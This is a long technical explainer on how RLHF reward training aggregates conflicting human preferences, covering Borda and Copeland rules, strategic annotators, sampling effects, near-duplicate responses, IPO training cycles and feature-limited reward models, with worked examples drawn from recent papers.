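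Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, any method that never rewards misreporting achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward in the worst case. With 40 annotators, that is 2.5%. They prove this by translating the training method into a voting rule and applying the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Such a method must either follow one annotator or choose between two fixed options, and either can be terrible for everyone else.

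Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise that fits a reward to each annotator separately and takes the median of the fitted parameters. An annotator whose value is already on one side of the median cannot move the median by making that value more extreme. Under further assumptions about the data and the available policies, the possible gain from misreporting shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of labels per annotator. The method requires a record of who gave each label, which standard reward-model training does not use. Other researchers have proposed payments that make honest labelling worthwhile, but Kleine Buening and colleagues think financial incentives are often impractical.

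These theorems are about what a determined annotator could do, but most paid annotators probably have little reason to try, since they want to be paid and keep the work. If an employer checks their labels against other people's, they gain by guessing what most others would answer, which distorts the data in a different way. The motive would be stronger for people with a stake in the outcome, such as employees voting on their own company's model in a public comparison.

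Annotators who can't see the other labels also lack the information they would need to lie effectively. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines strategic voting in terms of what a voter expects others to do, and a voter who guesses wrong can get a worse result. In the example population, suppose that all of the 40% who rank the responses A, B, C try to help A by claiming to prefer C to B. B's Borda score falls from 0.65 to 0.45 and A's stays at 0.50, but C's rises from 0.35 to 0.55, so these annotators' last choice comes first.

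Annotators who don't know how others labelled a prompt can still manipulate the result by pursuing the same aim across thousands of prompts, such as always marking down answers that mention a particular company. A useful measure of this risk is regret, An and Du's term for the most that a participant could gain by misreporting while everyone else's reports stay the same. Auction designers already train neural networks to keep regret low. A developer could estimate an annotator's regret by altering that person's labels and retraining, but An and Du caution that such estimates can be too low, because the search may miss the misreport that gains the most.

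## How do sampling and labelling change the ranking?

A Borda score is an average over opponents, so a developer can change the ranking by changing which responses are compared, even if nobody's preferences change. This usually happens by accident. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard pipeline, in which the language model writes both responses in each pair, so the responses it generates most often are also the most common opponents.

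### Common opponents count for more

Suppose a developer draws the two responses in each comparison independently, picking A, B and C with fixed probabilities, called weights. The table gives the Borda scores in the example population for four sets of weights.

| Weights of A, B and C | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.400 | B, A, C |
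| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.495 | 0.505 | C, A, B |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.535 | 0.530 | 0.225 | A, B, C |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.465 | 0.775 | 0.470 | B, C, A |

These scores count a response's comparison with itself as a tie, so those in the first row are closer to one half than the 0.65, 0.50 and 0.35 given earlier, but the ranking is the same. When A is common, a response's score depends mostly on how often it is preferred to A, so C gains because 55% prefer it to A. When B is common, A gains in the same way.

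Subtracting one score from another shows that A ranks above B when C's weight is below 1/9, C ranks above A when B's weight is below 1/9, and B ranks above C when A's weight is below 7/9. The ranking therefore agrees with each majority unless the third response appears too often. The three thresholds are proportional to the majority margins of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.70, and they add up to one. The weights also add up to one, so they can't all be below their thresholds, and their values determine which majority the ranking overrides.

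B's lead is fairly robust. If every combination of weights were equally likely, B would come first about 78% of the time, A 19% and C 4%. The changes at the top of the table are also small. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the logistic loss puts C only 0.02 above A. If β is 0.1, that difference multiplies the probability of C relative to A by about 1.2.

Sampling also affects the ranking when there is a Condorcet winner. Among the five people choosing a colour, blue is the Condorcet winner, but the loss ranks blue first only if green's weight is below one fifth. With equal weights of one third, it ranks red first.

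### Uneven comparisons

The Borda theorem requires a single set of weights to determine the comparison distribution, which is how often annotators see each pair. Otherwise, responses face different opponents, and a response that faces weak ones can have a high average win rate but only a modest reward.

*Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020) gives a dataset that shows this. X beats Y in 6 of 10 comparisons, Y beats Z in 100 of 101, and nobody compares X with Z. No single set of weights would produce these pair frequencies, because a developer who sometimes drew X and sometimes Z would sometimes draw them together.

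Y wins 94% of its comparisons and X only 60%, but a Bradley–Terry model ranks X first. The data contain no loop, so the model fits them exactly, with X above Y by log 1.5, or 0.41, and Y above Z by log 100, or 4.61. This ranking is reasonable because X's only opponent was strong, while Y won nearly all its comparisons against a weak one.

In the example population, leaving out one pair lets a developer get any of three rankings:

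| Pair that annotators never compare | Ranking | Share who prefer the last response to the first |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | A, B, C | 55% |
| A and B | B, C, A | 55% |
| B and C | C, A, B | 85% |

The ranking always gets the missing pair wrong. The model fits the remaining two pairs perfectly, so the error does not show up in the training loss. A developer who chooses pairs deliberately, for example to concentrate on the most informative candidates, could create such gaps without noticing.

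### Near-duplicate responses

A language model can word the same answer in many ways. Halpern and colleagues note that generated responses often cluster around a few kinds of answer, so the number of versions of each kind partly reflects how the developer sampled and filtered the responses.

In this cycle, repeating an answer helps whichever answer beats it. Suppose the ten responses are A, C and eight paraphrases of B that annotators like equally. If every pair is equally common, B's paraphrases have a combined weight of 0.8, which puts A first. With eight paraphrases of A instead, C would come first.

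Voting theorists call such copies clones. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) extend the idea to near-copies by representing each response as a point in a space where similar responses are close together. A method is robust to approximate clones if adding a response close enough to an existing one changes the existing rewards as little as we like and gives the two near-copies nearly equal rewards. They prove that the usual logistic loss, with a penalty on large rewards, is not robust in this sense.

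Their remedy gives each response y a weight w(y), the share of the whole space that is closer to y than to any other response in the dataset. The reweighted loss is

L_w(r) = −Σ w(y) w(z) P(y ≻ z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)) + (λ/2) Σ w(y) r(y)²,

where the first sum is over all ordered pairs and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This loss ranks responses by Σ_z w(z) P(y ≻ z), which is the Borda score with weights that come from the space instead of from how often the model wrote each answer.

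Procaccia and colleagues illustrate the weights with a square of side 1 and responses at three of its corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), which have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third response, at (0.9, 1), reduces the third response's weight to 0.025 and gives the copy 0.395. Their combined weight is 0.42, a little more than the original had alone, and the other two weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. If A, B and C each began with a third of the space, eight nearly identical paraphrases of B would share about a third, and B would be first again.

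The proof of robustness assumes that annotators' rewards change gradually across the space. This may fail when a small change in wording, such as adding "not", reverses the meaning. The developer also has to choose the space and the distance measure, and Halpern and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only relative to those choices. An odd response far from all the others gets a large weight, so the ranking may depend heavily on how the others do against it.

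Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on descriptions of Paris. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator, who gave different weight to food, art and romance. Under the standard loss, the topic with the highest average reward was romance before near-copies were added to the dataset and art afterwards, while the average rewards hardly changed under the reweighted loss. The researchers built the dataset to show the problem and say it doesn't indicate how common the problem is in practice.

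### Identity preference optimization

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study sampling in identity preference optimization, or IPO. This method resembles DPO, but it does not assume a Bradley–Terry model. It looks for the policy π that maximises

E[P(y ≻ z)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π generates y, and the developer draws the opponent z with fixed weights. The first term is the average Borda score of the policy's responses. IPO therefore uses the Borda score where the usual objective has a learned reward, and the best policy is

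π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(Borda(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

In practice, a developer does not need to calculate any Borda scores. Let h(y) = log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], which measures how much training has raised the probability of y. For each recorded choice, IPO minimizes

[h(y_w) − h(y_l) − 1/(2β)]².

This pulls the gap between winner and loser towards a fixed target, whereas the logistic loss would keep widening it as long as annotators agreed.

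In the example population, suppose the reference model gives A, B and C equal probability and β is 0.1. With equal weights, IPO gives B 67% of the time, A 24% and C 9%. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, it gives C 35% of the time, A 33% and B 32%.

Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed set of weights makes IPO give the Condorcet winner the highest probability in every population that has one. However, for any single population with a Condorcet winner, some set of weights puts that winner first. If nearly all the opponents are the winner itself, the winner scores about one half because it ties with itself, and every other response scores less because it loses to the winner.

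They prove a similar result for the Smith set, the smallest group of responses in which every member beats every response outside it. Some choice of weights gives every member a higher probability than any response outside the set. In the example population, all three responses belong to the Smith set, so this result doesn't help choose among them.

Recovering a whole ranking can be impossible. Suppose majorities rank four responses K, L, M, N, with these win probabilities:

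| | over L | over M | over N |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| L | | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| M | | | 0.55 |

K ranks above L only if the weights of K and L add up to more than 2/3, and M ranks above N only if the weights of M and N do too. No sampling distribution can meet both conditions, because its weights sum to 1, so neither IPO nor the logistic loss ever returns the majority ranking here.

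Sampling can't change the order if the population has strong stochastic transitivity, which includes every Bradley–Terry population. It can still change how strongly IPO favours the best response. Suppose a Bradley–Terry population has two good responses with rewards of 2 and 1 and many bad ones with rewards of −3. Against bad opponents, the good responses win 99.3% and 98.2% of the time, so with β at 0.1 IPO raises the better one's probability relative to the other by a factor of only 1.12. If the opponents are the two good responses in equal numbers, the factor is about 10. The logistic loss gives the same rewards either way, because it can fit a Bradley–Terry population exactly.

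To choose weights that favour a Condorcet winner, a developer needs some idea of which response it is. Chen and colleagues suggest estimating the win probabilities first, but they leave the method to future work. They also argue that sampling from a well-trained model would help naturally, because such a model produces better responses more often. This argument is weaker when the preferences are cyclic and the developer trains repeatedly.

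### Training in rounds

Developers often collect new comparisons from the latest version of a model and train again. If the model mostly gives A, annotators mostly compare other responses with A, so training favours C, which the majority prefers to A. Once C is common, training favours B for the same reason, and once B is common, it favours A. The model's most common response can keep changing from A to C to B and back to A without settling.

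Chen and colleagues analyse this process for IPO. In each round, a share s of the sampled responses comes from the current model and the rest from a fixed source. A number α between 0 and 1 sets how closely the reference policy follows the current model. If α is 0, the reference never changes, and if α is 1, each round starts from the previous round's model.

They consider a symmetric cycle of three in which each response beats the next with probability 1/2 + m. The original reference policy and the fixed source both give the three responses equal probability. A policy that does the same reproduces itself exactly, but it is unstable if

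α² + m²s²/(3β²) > 1.

A model that starts slightly away from equal probabilities then moves further away and keeps oscillating. For Condorcet's three equal groups, m is 1/6. If every response comes from the current model and the reference is fixed, the oscillation occurs when β is below about 0.096. The threshold is about 0.22 if α is 0.9, and if α is 1, the oscillation occurs for every β.

Chen and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees convergence for any population and any starting policy,

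α + s‖N‖/(2β) < 1.

N is the table of win probabilities, each minus one half, and ‖N‖ is its largest singular value, a measure of its overall size. For Condorcet's groups, with a fixed reference and all samples drawn from the current model, the guarantee applies when β is above about 0.144. A developer can therefore make training more stable by mixing in responses from a fixed source, keeping the reference closer to the original model, or using a larger β.

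The lead also cycles in the lopsided example population. With equal starting probabilities, β = 0.1, α = 1 and samples drawn only from the current model, B leads for the first three rounds and A takes over in the fourth. C overtakes A after about 35 rounds, and B returns to the lead about five rounds later. While A leads, C's probability falls to about one in 200,000. The calculation still accounts for C because it assumes exact win probabilities. A real training run has a limited number of samples, so annotators might never see C again and the model could stay at A.

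When preferences are strongly transitive, the danger is a loss of variety. Chen and colleagues prove that IPO eventually puts all its probability on the top response if α is 1 and no two adjacent responses in the ranking do equally well against every opponent. They reach similar conclusions about oscillation and loss of variety for DPO, although its best policy has no equally simple formula.

Chen and colleagues applied the update rule to tables of win probabilities without training a language model. They built the tables from NVIDIA's HelpSteer dataset, in which people scored each response separately on several qualities. For each pair of the four responses to a prompt, they picked one quality at random and used the logistic function to turn the difference in scores into a win probability. This gave 118 cyclic tables and 4,924 strongly transitive ones.

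Over 3,000 rounds, the policies on the cyclic tables generally oscillated more when α or s/β was larger. On the strongly transitive tables, the same changes concentrated the policy on fewer responses. These results support the theory for tables beyond the symmetric cycle, but they are weak evidence about human preferences because the researchers helped create the cycles by switching randomly between qualities.

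### One label per pair

The number of labels on each pair also affects the ranking. Xiao and colleagues consider a prompt for which annotators label every pair of responses exactly once. Every recorded win probability is then 0 or 1, so a response's Borda score depends only on how many others it beats. The loss therefore follows the Copeland rule, which ranks any Condorcet winner first and returns the majority ranking if one exists.

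The result needs a small penalty on large rewards, because nothing else limits the reward of a response that wins all its comparisons.

Xiao and colleagues propose that this result explains why reinforcement learning from human feedback works well in practice, even though Borda's rule can rank a Condorcet winner second. They argue that developers usually collect one label per pair because a second would double the cost. But the result applies to majorities in the recorded labels, and with one label per pair, each majority is just one person's choice.

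Suppose that, in the example of five people choosing a colour, a different person, chosen at random, labels each pair. Red always beats green. Blue beats red with probability 0.6 and green with probability 0.6, so it wins both comparisons 36% of the time. Red wins both of its comparisons whenever it beats blue, which is 40% of the time. The remaining 24% of the time, the labels form a loop and the three colours tie. The loss is therefore more likely to rank red first than blue, although blue is the population's Condorcet winner.

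If one person labels all three pairs consistently, the loss returns that person's ranking. Blue then comes first 60% of the time and red 40%. This is better for blue, but each ranking still reflects only one person's preferences.

### Majority voting before training

A developer can also collect several labels for each pair, take the majority choice and train on that alone. Xiao and colleagues call this Copeland RLHF and write the loss as

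−Σ 1[P(y ≻ z) > 1/2] · log σ(r(y) − r(z)),

where the sum is over all ordered pairs and 1[·] equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A majority of 85% now counts for no more than a majority of 55%. In the example population, all three responses therefore tie, and policy training leaves the reference model unchanged.

When the majority preferences contain no cycle, labelling each pair by majority vote can correct the ranking. Noothigattu and colleagues sampled sets of win probabilities for three responses in which the majority preferences formed a ranking. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the win probabilities gave a different ranking in 16.6% of cases. If the labels were the population's true majorities, minimising the loss would give the majority ranking every time.

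But a small panel may not find the true majorities. The chances below are for the colours, with a new random panel judging each pair.

| Labels per pair | Blue first | Red first | Three-way tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 40% | 24% |
| 3 | 42% | 35% | 23% |
| 5 | 47% | 32% | 22% |
| 25 | 72% | 15% | 13% |

These figures treat each prompt separately, but a reward model learns from many prompts. Suppose a thousand prompts ask for a colour in slightly different words, and each pair of colours is labelled once per prompt. A model that memorised every prompt separately could follow the recorded winner on each, but a model that gives each colour nearly the same reward on all the prompts would in effect have a thousand labels for each pair, with about 60% preferring blue to red. It would again rank the colours by their Borda scores in the population and put red first.

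Majority voting helps such a model only if the panels are large enough. With three labels per pair, blue wins about 65% of the majority votes against each of the other colours, for a Borda score of 0.65. Red wins about 35% against blue and 100% against green, for a score of 0.68, so red still comes first. With five labels, blue scores 0.68 and red 0.66, so blue comes first.

### What developers are known to do

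Published descriptions of labelling do not establish a single standard practice. Xiao and colleagues say that one label per comparison is usual, citing the cost and OpenAI's account of InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues, who wrote that account, also report that only one contractor labelled most comparisons. But InstructGPT's annotators ranked all the responses they saw, so minimising the loss for a single prompt would recover one annotator's ranking. Disagreement between annotators affects the result when the reward model generalises across prompts, and averaging their judgements then leads back to Borda's rule.

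Halpern and colleagues, by contrast, write that in many prominent deployments, developers take a majority vote before fitting the reward and treat the remaining disagreement as noise. The two accounts may describe different systems. One would need to know how many people labelled each pair, and whether the developer combined their labels before training, to tell which rule a given system approximates.

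In another common arrangement, the model writes two new responses for each comparison an annotator makes. Procaccia and colleagues point out that each response may then appear in only one comparison, whereas their theory assumes many comparisons of every pair. They suggest grouping similar responses and treating each group as a single candidate. Without such grouping, the ranking depends on which responses the reward model treats as similar.

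## What changes when the reward is computed from limited features?

The Borda theorem assumes that training can set each response's reward independently. A real reward model turns a prompt and a response into a list of numbers, called features or an embedding, and its last layer computes the reward from them. The same weights score every response, so training can't raise one reward without also moving the rewards of responses with similar features. This lets the model score responses that no annotator has seen. It may also prevent training from reaching rewards that rank responses by their Borda scores, in which case the guarantees of Borda's rule, including Pareto optimality, can fail.

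### Linear rewards

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest case, which they call linear social choice. Each response y has a fixed list of d features, φ(y), and the reward is a weighted sum of them,

r(y) = θ · φ(y) = θ₁φ₁(y) + … + θ_dφ_d(y).

The reward is a weighted sum of features, and training chooses only the weights θ. Each annotator also ranks responses by a weighted sum of the same features, but with their own weights. The reward could therefore reproduce any one annotator's ranking exactly, and problems arise only when a single reward has to fit all the annotators.

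Few rankings are possible when there are few features. If length is the only feature, the reward can rank responses only from longest to shortest or from shortest to longest. With two features, a linear reward can produce at most 72 of the 362,880 rankings of nine responses.

The condition behind the Borda theorem also becomes weaker. With free rewards, each response's predicted wins must equal its actual wins. With linear rewards and equally common pairs, setting the derivative of the logistic loss to zero gives only

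Σ_y φ(y) · [predicted wins of y − actual wins of y] = 0.

The fitted reward must satisfy one equation per feature instead of one per response. A model with two features and six responses can mispredict every response's total wins, as long as the errors cancel in two weighted sums, one for each feature.

### How training can reverse a unanimous preference

Ge and colleagues prove that minimizing a loss over linear rewards can violate both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. Their definition of majority consistency applies only when some linear reward can produce the majority ranking. The theorem covers the logistic loss and most other commonly used convex losses, including the hinge loss used in support vector machines.

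The proof starts with two groups that rank three responses in opposite orders, 60% as A, B, C and 40% as C, B, A. The responses have features (2, 1) for A, (1, 1) for B and (0, 0) for C. These points do not lie on one line, so two weights can produce any reward gaps among them. Minimizing the logistic loss puts neighbouring rewards about 0.27 apart, which requires a weight of about 0.27 on the first feature and zero on the second.

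Next, add a near-copy of each response, with features (1.9, 1) for A′, (0.9, 1) for B′ and (−0.1, 0.05) for C′. Let the majority have weights (1, 3) and the minority (−1, 0). The majority then ranks the six responses A, A′, B, B′, C′, C, and the minority ranks them C′, C, B′, B, A′, A. Everyone prefers C′ to C. (The published proof gives the majority weights of (1, 1), which would put C above C′, but a larger second weight repairs it.)

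Fitting the logistic loss to all 15 pairs gives weights of about (0.22, 0.09).

| Response | Features | Borda score | Linear reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| A′ | (1.9, 1) | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| B | (1, 1) | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| B′ | (0.9, 1) | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| C′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 0.52 | −0.02 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0.32 | 0 |

The reward orders 14 of the 15 pairs as the majority does. The exception is C′ and C, the only pair on which everybody agrees. Rewards not limited by the features would have tied C′ with B and ranked C last.

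In general, as the copies move closer to the originals, the loss from comparing a response with its own copy becomes nearly the same for all weights. The remaining twelve pairs repeat the original three comparisons four times each. The best weights therefore approach those for A, B and C alone, which favour the first feature, on which C beats C′.

In this example the error is small. The reward for C is 0.018 higher than for C′, so with β at 0.1, policy training would raise the probability of C relative to C′ by a factor of about 1.2. The proof requires the two responses to be close in the feature space, which keeps their rewards close too. It shows that the reversal can happen, but not that it is common or large.

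### Why a unanimous preference can lose

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives a smaller example that makes the cause easier to see. It has one annotator and three responses, and it fixes the length of the weight vector at one. The annotator's weights are (0.5, 1) and the features are (1, 0) for A, (0, 0) for B and (−0.1, 0.1) for C, so the annotator ranks the responses A, C, B.

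Two of the three comparisons involve A, which is far from the others, and the loss on both falls as the first weight grows. C and B differ by only 0.1 in each feature, so no weights of length one can change the loss on that comparison by much. The best weights, about (0.998, 0.055), rank B above C. Hollender and Kraiczy describe the fixed length as a budget. Training uses it where it lowers the loss most, on directions that occur often or on pairs whose features are far apart.

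Without the limit on the weight vector's length, the weights could grow until the reward matched all three of a single annotator's comparisons. With several annotators, disagreement also limits the weights, because opposing choices on a pair keep its reward gap from growing. If two responses are similar, the difference in their features may then be too small for even an undisputed comparison between them to affect how training sets the weights within that limit.

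Thousands of annotators rarely agree unanimously, and unanimity can't be detected from one label per pair. Hollender and Kraiczy think Pareto optimality matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, as in Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model compare responses using a list of principles. A violation would then mean giving the higher reward to a response that is both less helpful and more toxic.

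### More flexible rewards

Replacing a linear reward with a polynomial in the features does not guarantee Pareto optimality or majority consistency. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that for any fixed degree k, some dataset with two features and three linear annotators makes the logistic loss violate both.

Two of the three annotators care only about getting more of the first feature, and the third cares only about getting more of the second. The construction places k(k + 1) + 1 responses so that the polynomial −φ₁ − φ₂ gives them exactly the rewards that training would produce if each response's reward could be set freely. Because there are so many responses, spread over k lines, no other polynomial of degree k gives them those rewards. The construction then adds a near-copy of one response, slightly higher on both features. All three annotators prefer the copy, but the trained reward stays close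 to −φ₁ − φ₂ and ranks it below the original. This takes eight responses in total for polynomials of degree 2 and 112 for degree 10.

In this theorem, the polynomial's degree is fixed before the dataset is chosen. If the dataset is fixed first, a polynomial of high enough degree can assign any rewards to its responses, and Pareto optimality holds again for those responses. The theorem therefore concerns reward functions that are too simple for the number of responses they rank.

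Hollender and Kraiczy prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. For any width of at least two, Pareto optimality can fail under some bound on the size of the parameters. They conjecture that the same holds for deeper networks that take frozen embeddings (features that training leaves unchanged) as input, and for transformers, the networks used in language models, when the architecture is fixed.

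### More even comparisons

The other remedy is to change the data. A linear annotator's choice between two responses depends only on the direction of the difference between their features. Hollender and Kraiczy assume that comparisons cover all directions equally and that every difference has the same length. Under these assumptions, they prove that the trained linear reward is Pareto optimal if at least two annotators have different directions. The guarantee also applies to responses outside the dataset because it holds for every direction in the feature space.

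With such even data, each annotator's contribution to the loss depends only on the length of θ and its angle to that annotator's weights, and a smaller angle gives a smaller loss. Suppose every annotator prefers a move in some direction and θ does not. Turning θ towards that direction by the right amount reduces its angle to every annotator's weights. Every contribution to the loss then falls, so the original θ did not minimise the loss.

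The lengths may also vary within some bound, as long as their distribution is the same for every direction and every annotator. The guarantee can fail if the lengths depend on the direction. Hollender and Kraiczy give a two-feature example in which the directions are uniform but differences are longer in some directions than in others, and the reward violates Pareto optimality. A developer can correct the lengths by rescaling each difference inside the loss. Correcting the directions may require reweighting or new comparisons, and the result holds only for perfectly uniform coverage. Real pairs are unlikely to be close to uniform, because responses differ in some ways, such as word count, much more often than in others.

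Even ideal data does not restore majority consistency. If 51% of annotators have one set of weights and 49% have another, majority consistency requires the reward to follow the 51% on every comparison, and to switch completely to the other group if the 51% share drops below half. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is desirable, since many developers would prefer something in between.

### Rules that count reversals directly

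Ge and colleagues prove that training on majority-vote labels restores majority consistency for linear rewards. But it does not restore Pareto optimality, and neither does any other rule that uses only the direction of each majority, because such a rule treats a unanimous preference the same as a narrow majority. When rewards are unrestricted, a rule of this kind can still satisfy both conditions, as Copeland's rule does. A linear reward, however, may be unable to produce the Copeland ranking, and then it has to rank some pairs against the majority.

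Ge and colleagues therefore use the unanimous preferences separately, in a rule that considers only rankings that a linear reward can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. The rule picks the response with the most majority wins among those that could come first in such a ranking, then fills the remaining places in the same way. It satisfies both axioms, but it can require solving on the order of n² optimisation problems for n responses, and it relies on everyone's ranking being linear in the features.

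Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop that assumption. They give each response an adjustment s(y) on top of its linear reward and solve a single problem, which is to minimise

Σ_y |s(y)| + λ Σ max(0, η − θ · [φ(y) − φ(z)]).

The second sum runs over the pairs in which a majority prefers y to z. For each of these pairs, the adjusted reward of y must exceed that of z by at least a small margin η. If the majority preferences form cycles, the method first drops enough of them to break every cycle, without dropping any unanimous preference. The weights must lie between −1 and 1. With a larger λ, the method relies more on the linear part and less on the adjustments.

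The adjusted rewards satisfy both axioms. But a new response has no adjustment, so a developer can deploy only θ, which is not guaranteed to satisfy them. The method is designed to make θ alone reverse as few preferences as possible.

Nasipuri and colleagues tested it on data from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts statements to help groups find common ground. In each group, five people ranked four statements on one question. The test used 500 questions. The features came from a frozen sentence encoder (a network that turns a text into a list of numbers) and were sometimes compressed to fewer dimensions. The table shows the share of preferences that each linear reward reversed.

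| Features | Majority preferences, new method | Majority preferences, Bradley–Terry | Unanimous preferences, new method | Unanimous preferences, Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 1.4% | 17.5% | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| 500 | 13.3% | 20.5% | 5.1% | 3.3% |
| 150 | 23.5% | 25.7% | 9.3% | 8.3% |

The majority columns include the unanimous preferences. With all 768 features, the new method did far better on both majority and unanimous preferences. With fewer features, its advantage on majority preferences shrank, and it reversed more unanimous preferences than Bradley–Terry did. One likely reason is that the logistic loss on individual votes gives a 5-to-0 preference more weight than a 3-to-2 one, while the new method weights them equally.

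The 1.4% is also optimistic, because Nasipuri and colleagues counted reversals on the same preferences they had used for fitting. Four statements on each of 500 questions give 1,500 independent reward gaps, and 768 weights can memorise many of them. The figures do not measure how well either reward would rank new statements, but they show that reversals of unanimous preferences occur in real data when features are limited. For Bradley–Terry, these reversals fell from 8.3% to 2.2% as features were added.

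### Two sources of misfit

Limited features also affect how well a reward can fit cyclic judgements. Dong and colleagues consider any reward that depends on a response only through its features, so that responses with identical features get identical rewards. Let p be the true win probability for a pair. Let p_φ be the average of p over all the pairs that the features cannot distinguish from this one. If L* is the lowest loss any predictor could reach, then

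L(r) − L* = E[KL(p ‖ p_φ)] + E[KL(p_φ ‖ σ(r(y) − r(z)))].

The first term is the information that the features lose by merging different responses. The second is the error from fitting one score per response to what remains. The split is exact because the reward makes the same prediction for every pair in a merged group, so the second term depends only on the group's average.

Their example is Condorcet's symmetric cycle, with features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) for its three responses. If the reward is computed from only the first feature, the first and third responses are indistinguishable. The second response loses to one of them and beats the other by the same margin, so on average it ties with the pair, and the cycle no longer appears in the data. This discards 0.057 nats of information per comparison of different responses, but the model fits what remains with no error. When the reward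 is computed from both features, no information is lost, but the whole cycle remains in the data. The best fit then gives all three responses equal rewards, with a fitting error of the same 0.057 nats.

In the lopsided example population, the total does change.

| What the features distinguish | Information lost | Cost of one score | Total (nats per comparison) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.093 | 0 | 0.093 |
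| B from the other two, but not A from C | 0.063 | 0 | 0.063 |
| All three responses | 0 | 0.053 | 0.053 |

Better features remove the first cost and expose the second. Dong and colleagues express the tension as a lower bound,

L(r) − L* ≥ 2e + ½ℓ²P,

which holds for rewards whose predictions are no more extreme than p_φ. Here e is the average of (p − p_φ)². P is the chance that three randomly drawn responses form a cycle, as seen through the features, with every majority at least ½ + δ. It weights each cycle by the smallest p_φ(1 − p_φ) among its three pairs. The developer can choose any δ between 0 and ½, and ℓ is the log-odds of ½ + δ.

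For the symmetric cycle with both features and δ = 1/6, the bound is 0.012 nats. The actual excess is 0.038 nats, which is lower than the 0.057 above because a third of independently drawn pairs contain the same response twice.

If each new feature only adds distinctions, e cannot rise. Dong and colleagues prove that a lower bound on P then cannot fall. They conclude that both very coarse and very rich features can be suboptimal, and that the best number of features depends on the dataset.

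That conclusion does not follow for the lowest loss a reward can reach, because adding features never raises it, as the table illustrates. A model with richer features can always give no weight to the extra distinctions and assign merged responses the same reward as before. The second part of the loss can therefore grow by at most as much as the first part shrinks.

### The experiments

Dong and colleagues measured both terms on synthetic preferences and on three real datasets: Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi) and MT-Bench (human judgements of chatbot answers). In the synthetic data, several types of annotator shared a common ranking but also had preferences that formed cycles when pooled. For the real data, frozen sentence encoders supplied the features. At each feature dimension, the researchers grouped items with identical features and fitted one score per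 group.

In every dataset, as the dimension grew, the information loss fell and the loss from fitting one score rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate dimension. The theory predicts the first two results, but it does not explain the third where the features were nested, as in the synthetic data, because exact fitting would have made the total level off or keep falling. Dong and colleagues fitted the scores by gradient descent, which may have stopped short of the minimum when there were many groups. In the DPO tests, instead of fitting scores, they averaged a fixed policy's implicit rewards within each group, so finer groups would not necessarily fit better.

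They also simulated ten rounds of training, each of which shifted the responses towards those with higher rewards, and the total excess loss rose over the rounds. They prove that this process can settle only when all the responses still in use have the same reward. They regard such an end point as degenerate, but it need not be a failure, because a model that always gives its best response also satisfies the condition.

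### Whether hiding a cycle helps

Coarse features hide a cycle from the reward model, but they don't remove the disagreement among people. In the symmetric case, hiding the cycle has no benefit because the rewards are equal either way. In the lopsided population, merging A with C removes the loss from fitting a cycle but raises the total loss. It also leaves the choice between A and C to the reference model, although 55% of people prefer C. Tracking only the second term, the loss from fitting a cycle, would mislead a developer because that term would be zero for a model with no features at all.

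Using fewer features can still help when data is limited, because a model with fewer scores to estimate may predict new comparisons better. A developer may also decide that some differences should not count. If A and C differ only in tone, and tone produces the cycle, then ignoring tone gives a clear ranking based on everything else. But this is a judgement about which preferences should count, and a lower fitting loss is not evidence that the judgement is right.

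### Networks that learn their own features

All these results assume fixed features, but Ouyang and colleagues trained the whole network for InstructGPT's reward model. Training the whole network can move C′ away from C in feature space if that fits the labels better. A large enough network can assign any reward to each response in its training data independently, and then the Borda theorem and its guarantees hold for those responses.

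The results for fixed features remain relevant to responses outside the training data, because their rewards depend entirely on what the network learned from other responses. They may also matter within the training data, since developers usually stop training before the network fits every label. Differences that are frequent or large in the data would then shape the rewards first, much as they do in Hollender and Kraiczy's budget. This is only an analogy, because their theorems cover minimizers of the loss, not networks whose training stops early.

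The experiments are inconclusive because both Nasipuri and colleagues and Dong and colleagues used frozen sentence encoders with at most a few hundred features. A modern reward model has several thousand features in its last layer and adapts them to the task. In the Habermas Machine data, reversals of unanimous preferences became rarer with more features, so a fully trained model would probably have fewer of them.

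## Which preference models can represent cycles?

Even a network that learns its own features cannot represent a cycle if it gives each response one reward. A model trained with the same logistic loss can represent cycles if it scores each pair of responses separately. Suppose it gives each pair a score s(y, z), with s(z, y) = −s(y, z), and predicts that a share σ(s(y, z)) of the population prefers y to z. The loss on a pair is lowest when its score equals the log-odds of y's win probability against z. The scores of different pairs can be set independently, so every pair can reach its own minimum, even when the preferences form a cycle.

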